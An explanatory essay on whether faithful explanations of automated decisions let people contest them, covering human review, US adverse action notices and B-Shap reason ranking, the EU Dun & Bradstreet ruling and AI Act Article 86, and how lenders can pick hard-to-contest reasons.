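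A faithful explanation can be inadequate too. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactual explanations are a poor way to detect errors in data or computation. For example, a bank might truthfully tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with £5,000 more income. If its records contain a missed payment that belongs to someone else, this explanation gives her no reason to suspect it. She needs to see her data to find the mistake. Buijsman accepts that access to the data is enough for errors of this kind, and thinks explanations are indispensable only for disputes about the reasoning.

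One explanation is therefore unlikely to serve every stage of a review. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) leaves open whether an explanation that helps someone decide to appeal is also enough for the appeal itself, a question that matters again in legal appeals. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) prefers directly interpretable systems to explanations added afterwards, which would avoid much of the difficulty and is close to Rudin's position.

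### Is this just accuracy over a longer period?

Successful review corrects wrong decisions and improves later ones. Someone who values explanations for their effect on accuracy could therefore argue that her standard already covers the benefits of review. She would measure accuracy after the review instead of before it, include the next year's decisions, and subtract the cost of the reviewers' time. Guo and colleagues' framework could accommodate this by treating the reviewer as another decision-maker.

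This seems right about correcting errors, and Buijsman himself presents it as an argument from outcomes. The argument still changes which experiments are worth running. Haag estimates that explanations improve people's performance on the task in front of them by about a tenth of a standard deviation. That estimate doesn't cover any benefit that appears when a second person reviews the decisions, so it doesn't rule one out.

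The two standards differ more when nobody learns the outcome, as can happen when a patient doesn't have a biopsy. A reviewer can then check only the physician's reasons, but can still find that the physician relied on another patient's film. To know whether the reviewers judged well, researchers would need a substitute for the outcome, such as a panel of specialists.

It is also uncertain whether explanations lead to better repairs in the long run. Buijsman concedes that this hope may be partly wishful thinking. Even when developers know why a deep learning system made a mistake, their main remedy is to retrain it on different data, and changing its internal parts directly can have unintended effects. Sometimes developers don't need an explanation to find the cause. For example, when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the resemblance was obvious.

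### Rubber stamps and signatures

An organisation can require review without getting real scrutiny. Spatola's later article warns of "procedural theater", in which a person approves every output because questioning one takes time and brings no reward. A fluent rationale may make this worse because the reviewer can cite it if the decision turns out badly. ScienceBlog reports a study led by Maria De-Arteaga in which explanations did not help people overseeing an AI system make better or fairer decisions.

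People may not want explanations. The Harvard research institute D3 describes experiments in which people avoided explanations that might have forced them to confront discrimination they profited from. People also undervalued explanations because they didn't foresee how these would combine with what they already knew. If reviewers can choose whether to open an explanation, some will skip it when it matters most.

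The usual reply is to make someone answerable for the review. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) compares this with a surgeon signing a consent form or an auditor signing a company's accounts. For the biopsy, the record would list the network's version, the reasons given, the person who checked them, any disagreement, and what happened as a result. The record has some value even if the explanation was unfaithful, because it shows who accepted it and on what evidence. It also makes it harder for the physician to blame the network or for the developer to blame the physician.

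But the paper also warns that a record can make people answerable without making them accountable, unless something in it can lead to a correction or a sanction. A reviewer's objection to a biopsy, for example, has to reach someone who can stop the procedure. If someone enters it after the biopsy, it shows only that the reviewer had doubts.

There is some evidence that accountability makes people more careful. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) cites earlier findings that accountability increases engagement and reduces harmful biases in people who work with automation. SERVSIG, a network of service researchers, advises companies to tell employees that someone will ask them why they approved an output. A hospital could test whether this works by slipping old cases with known errors into the reviewers' queue and counting how many they approve, much as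 researchers do in auditing games.

Accountability can also distort decisions. If the hospital investigates every missed cancer but never a needless biopsy, a reviewer who has to sign her name will be tempted to let every biopsy go ahead, regardless of the reasons given.

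## What does the law require of stated reasons?

When an American bank refuses someone a loan, it must tell them the main reasons, and they must be the real ones. The bank has already decided, so its explanation can't make that decision more accurate. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant because of her short credit history but tells her it was because of a missed payment. If she becomes more careful with her bills and later gets a loan elsewhere, the false reason will have helped her, but the bank will still have broken the rule.

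### Adverse action notices

Lenders give these reasons in a letter called an adverse action notice. Shanklin and colleagues trace the requirement to the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. Regulation B implements the Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on the regulation. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. Under the regulation itself, telling the applicant that she fell short of the qualifying score isn't enough.

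The commentary sets a much lower standard for a notice's clarity. It doesn't require a specific number of reasons, though it advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. If the age of an applicant's car was a reason for the decision, the lender must tell her, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. Giving a more plausible reason instead would violate the rule, even if she would find it easier to accept.

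The same standard applies when people make the decision. If an applicant passes the automated scoring but an employee then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed. If her score falls in a grey area and an employee refuses her after further assessment, the reasons must come from both stages. So a bank that left all refusals to employees, as in Buijsman's insurance example, would still owe applicants an accurate account of the employees' reasons.

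Shanklin and colleagues describe two purposes of the notices. Congress thought that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions, but this works only if they can't substitute an innocent reason for the real one. The notices are also meant to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their applications or correct mistakes.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

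In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular stating that lenders must give applicants accurate reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. It was one of 67 documents withdrawn that day, and the withdrawals are not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*. The withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B, which impose the duty, and the commentary has no exception for models that are hard to explain.

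The CFPB then amended Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the new rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy that disproportionately hurt a protected group could be unlawful even if nobody intended the harm. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes. Shanklin and colleagues point out that it kept the notice requirement and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

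On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued to challenge the changes, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Whatever the court decides about the effects test, lenders will probably still have to give accurate reasons. The notices were never a good way to find unintended bias, because each applicant sees only her own, which can't show a pattern across thousands of refusals.

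### How one bank would choose the reasons

A lender with a complex model needs a way to decide which factors were the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Nair and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related inputs into factors that an applicant could understand, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses a method called Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap, to divide the difference between their scores among the factors. The bank lists the factors with the largest shares as the principal reasons.

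The following credit refusal is adapted from an example by Shanklin and colleagues. The score measures risk of default on a logarithmic scale, and a higher score means greater risk. The bank refuses anyone who scores more than 6 points above a reference profile, and the applicant scores 9.5 points above it. Her missed payment adds 3 points and her recent applications for credit add 2.5. Her short credit history and high card balances together add 4 points, but neither adds anything alone.

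To calculate the shares, the bank starts with the reference profile and switches the factors to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the score rises at each step. It does this for all 24 possible orders and averages the results. The missed payment adds 3 points in every order. The card balances add 4 points in the 12 orders where the short history is switched before them and nothing in the other 12, so their average is 2. The short history also gets 2, and the four shares add up to 9.5.

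| Factor | B-Shap share | Score if only this factor matched the reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 3 | 6.5 | Refused |
| Recent applications | 2.5 | 7 | Refused |
| High card balances | 2 | 5.5 | Approved |
| Short credit history | 2 | 5.5 | Approved |

If the notice has room for two, the bank can rank every pair of reasons by its mean share. The missed payment and the recent applications come first, with a mean of (3 + 2.5) / 2 = 2.75. The card balances and the short history come last, with a mean of 2.

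Shanklin and colleagues prove that a version of faithfulness correlation produces the same ranking. This version changes random groups of factors to their reference values, giving more weight to certain group sizes, and correlates the fall in the score with the fraction of the listed reasons that the group contains. In this example, the correlation is 0.69 for the first pair and 0.43 for the last. The bank can therefore reasonably argue that its notice is faithful.

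But the notice directs the applicant to the wrong problems. She would still be refused if she fixed either of the listed ones, but she would get the loan if she fixed either of the unlisted ones. She would also have no particular reason to check the high card balance if it was a clerical error.

### What the notice can settle

Shanklin and colleagues ask which of the bank's choices the form and purpose of the notice can justify, and they find good reasons for choosing a reference profile close to the approval threshold. The notice is supposed to explain why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving her, and to show her where she fell short. One of the selection methods in the CFPB's commentary also compares her with applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing minimum.

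The choice can change the stated reason even for a very simple model. Suppose a model adds 0.2 points for each year by which an applicant's credit history is shorter than the reference, and 0.05 points for each extra percentage point of her card limit that she uses. The applicant has a history of 4 years and uses 60 per cent of her limit.

| Reference profile | Points from history | Points from card balances | First reason |
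|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong: 20 years, 10% | 3.2 | 2.5 | Short history |
| Just approved: 6 years, 30% | 0.4 | 1.5 | High balances |

Both calculations are correct. The second is more useful to an applicant who wants to qualify, because she doesn't need to match the bank's best customers. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but their illustration uses a favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each input. The commentary doesn't settle which reference to use either, because its other example compares the applicant with the average of *all* applicants.

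It is harder to say how the bank should treat factors that act together. Splitting the 4 points between history and balances avoids counting them twice, which makes sense if a "principal reason" is a factor with a large share of the responsibility for the decision. But if the notice is meant to show people which changes would help them most, splitting the points can hide those changes.

Ranking factors by what would happen if each changed alone doesn't work in general. Suppose the model adds a 4-point penalty if an applicant has *either* a short history or high balances, and she has both. Changing only one would leave the penalty in place, so this method would give both factors zero, although together they account for all 4 points. B-Shap would sensibly give each 2. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that there are considerations on both sides in this setting but no rule for choosing between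 the methods, and that a bank using the B-Shap ranking should have to justify it.

### The European right to an explanation

European law ties explanations more closely to appeals. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to significant, solely automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this included an explanation of the individual decision, partly because the GDPR mentions one only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding by itself.

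The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, so it could hardly explain the refusal.

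The court ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, which means the explanation must be faithful. It must also be concise and intelligible, so a company can't comply merely by handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation. Finally, it must help people give their view of the decision and contest it, which is the main purpose of the right.

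For a deep network these demands conflict, because any account short enough to read leaves out most of the computation. The Court of Justice did not set a test for whether a shortened account is still faithful. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court suggests telling people how much different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and someone with access to the model can check it by changing the data and rerunning the model.

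CK needed less information to appeal than to win. Her credit seemed good, so the refusal was enough to make her suspicious, but it didn't show what had gone wrong. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should get her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. To let her verify all this, the company would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

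Such a list could expose other people's data, and the company claimed its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a company making such a claim must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't deny access just because a trade secret is involved.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right that can apply when a person makes the final decision. Article 86 covers significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if the person affected believes the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. It entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, unless other EU law gives her that right. If an employee consults a model's score and then refuses a loan, the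 applicant might need this right, because the GDPR provision covers decisions made solely by automated means.

Article 86 most clearly requires explanations to be intelligible. It doesn't repeat the Court of Justice's phrase "actually applied", although a false account of the system's role would hardly be meaningful. A recital adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. But the system's role is not the same as its reasoning, so a bank might argue that it had complied by telling the applicant that her high risk score was decisive, without explaining what produced the score.

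It is also unclear whether a loan applicant can rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone many of the duties concerning high-risk systems. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, which keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date and lists the exceptions. Article 86 isn't among them, so it appears to apply already. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (Leaseurope, 2026) reports that systems used to assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, and that the rules for such stand-alone systems apply from 2 December 2027.

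### Choosing the reason that is hardest to contest

A company may be able to choose among several faithful explanations, and it has an interest in which one it gives. Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg argued in 2022 that explanations constructed after a decision fail in adversarial contexts, where the company and the person affected want different things. Citing them, Shanklin and colleagues write that such explanations are ambiguous, which lets a company select ones that are hard to contest.

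In the simple model above, a bank that would rather not hear from the applicant again can compare her with the very strong profile and cite her short credit history as the reason. She can't dispute that her history is 4 years long, and she can do little about it except wait. If the bank used the barely approved profile instead, it would cite her card balances, which she could pay down or might find to be wrong. The model is fully readable, so replacing black boxes with interpretable models, as Rudin recommends, wouldn't remove the bank's freedom to choose the comparison.

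The bank also chooses how to group inputs, which can change the reasons it states. If four measures of card use contribute 1 point each and a missed payment contributes 3, the card measures rank above the missed payment when grouped as one factor worth 4 points. If the bank lists them separately, all four rank below the missed payment and could drop off a short notice.

One remedy is to require the bank to choose its reference, grouping and ranking method in advance and use them for every applicant. This would stop it from picking the most convenient explanation for each one. But it could still test several methods on past refusals and adopt the one that most often attributes refusals to credit history. Shanklin and colleagues therefore recommend that whoever evaluates an explanation report and justify the choices behind the evaluation. A bank that did this would have to justify using a 20-year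 credit history as the reference for a customer who needed only 6 years.

Applicants can't easily judge such a defence, so someone with access to the model would have to check it. The Court of Justice's arrangement for trade secrets could allow this, since an authority that received the formula could recalculate the reasons with a different reference. But the authority would have to decide which reference is appropriate. Otherwise it could confirm only that the bank had calculated the reasons correctly from its own reference.

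A company has less control over what people see when it must give them the data behind a decision. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct inaccuracies. An applicant whose card balance was recorded wrongly could find the error even if the bank had given only her credit history as the reason. She still wouldn't learn how much each item mattered, so the law is more useful for correcting bad data than for challenging bad inferences.

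### Reasons that an applicant can't act on

A faithful reason can be of little practical use. An applicant refused for a short credit history can't make it longer by next month, and she can't learn from a notice that gives only this reason how long she would have to wait. Even when she can act on the reason, doing so may not get her approved. In the four-factor example, an applicant who acted on a truthful notice by getting the missed payment removed from her record would still have been refused, by half a point.

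The Court of Justice's suggestion would help here, because an explanation of how changes in the data would have affected the result can include an amount. If the bank told the applicant that she would have qualified with a 6-year credit history, she could decide whether to wait or look for a lender that gives credit history less weight. American law doesn't require the notice to include this, since the lender needn't describe how or why a factor counted against her.

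Listing only things that people can change would be a mistake. If a short history was a principal reason, omitting it would break the American rule and could lead the applicant to fix something less important. A lender can add advice but must still give the real reasons.

A reason that nobody can act on may also be the one most worth contesting. The Vienna court's expert gave date of birth, sex and address as examples of personal data that might have gone into CK's score. CK couldn't have changed the first two to get a €10 phone contract, but if they had counted against her, she would have had a much better argument that the company shouldn't have scored her that way.
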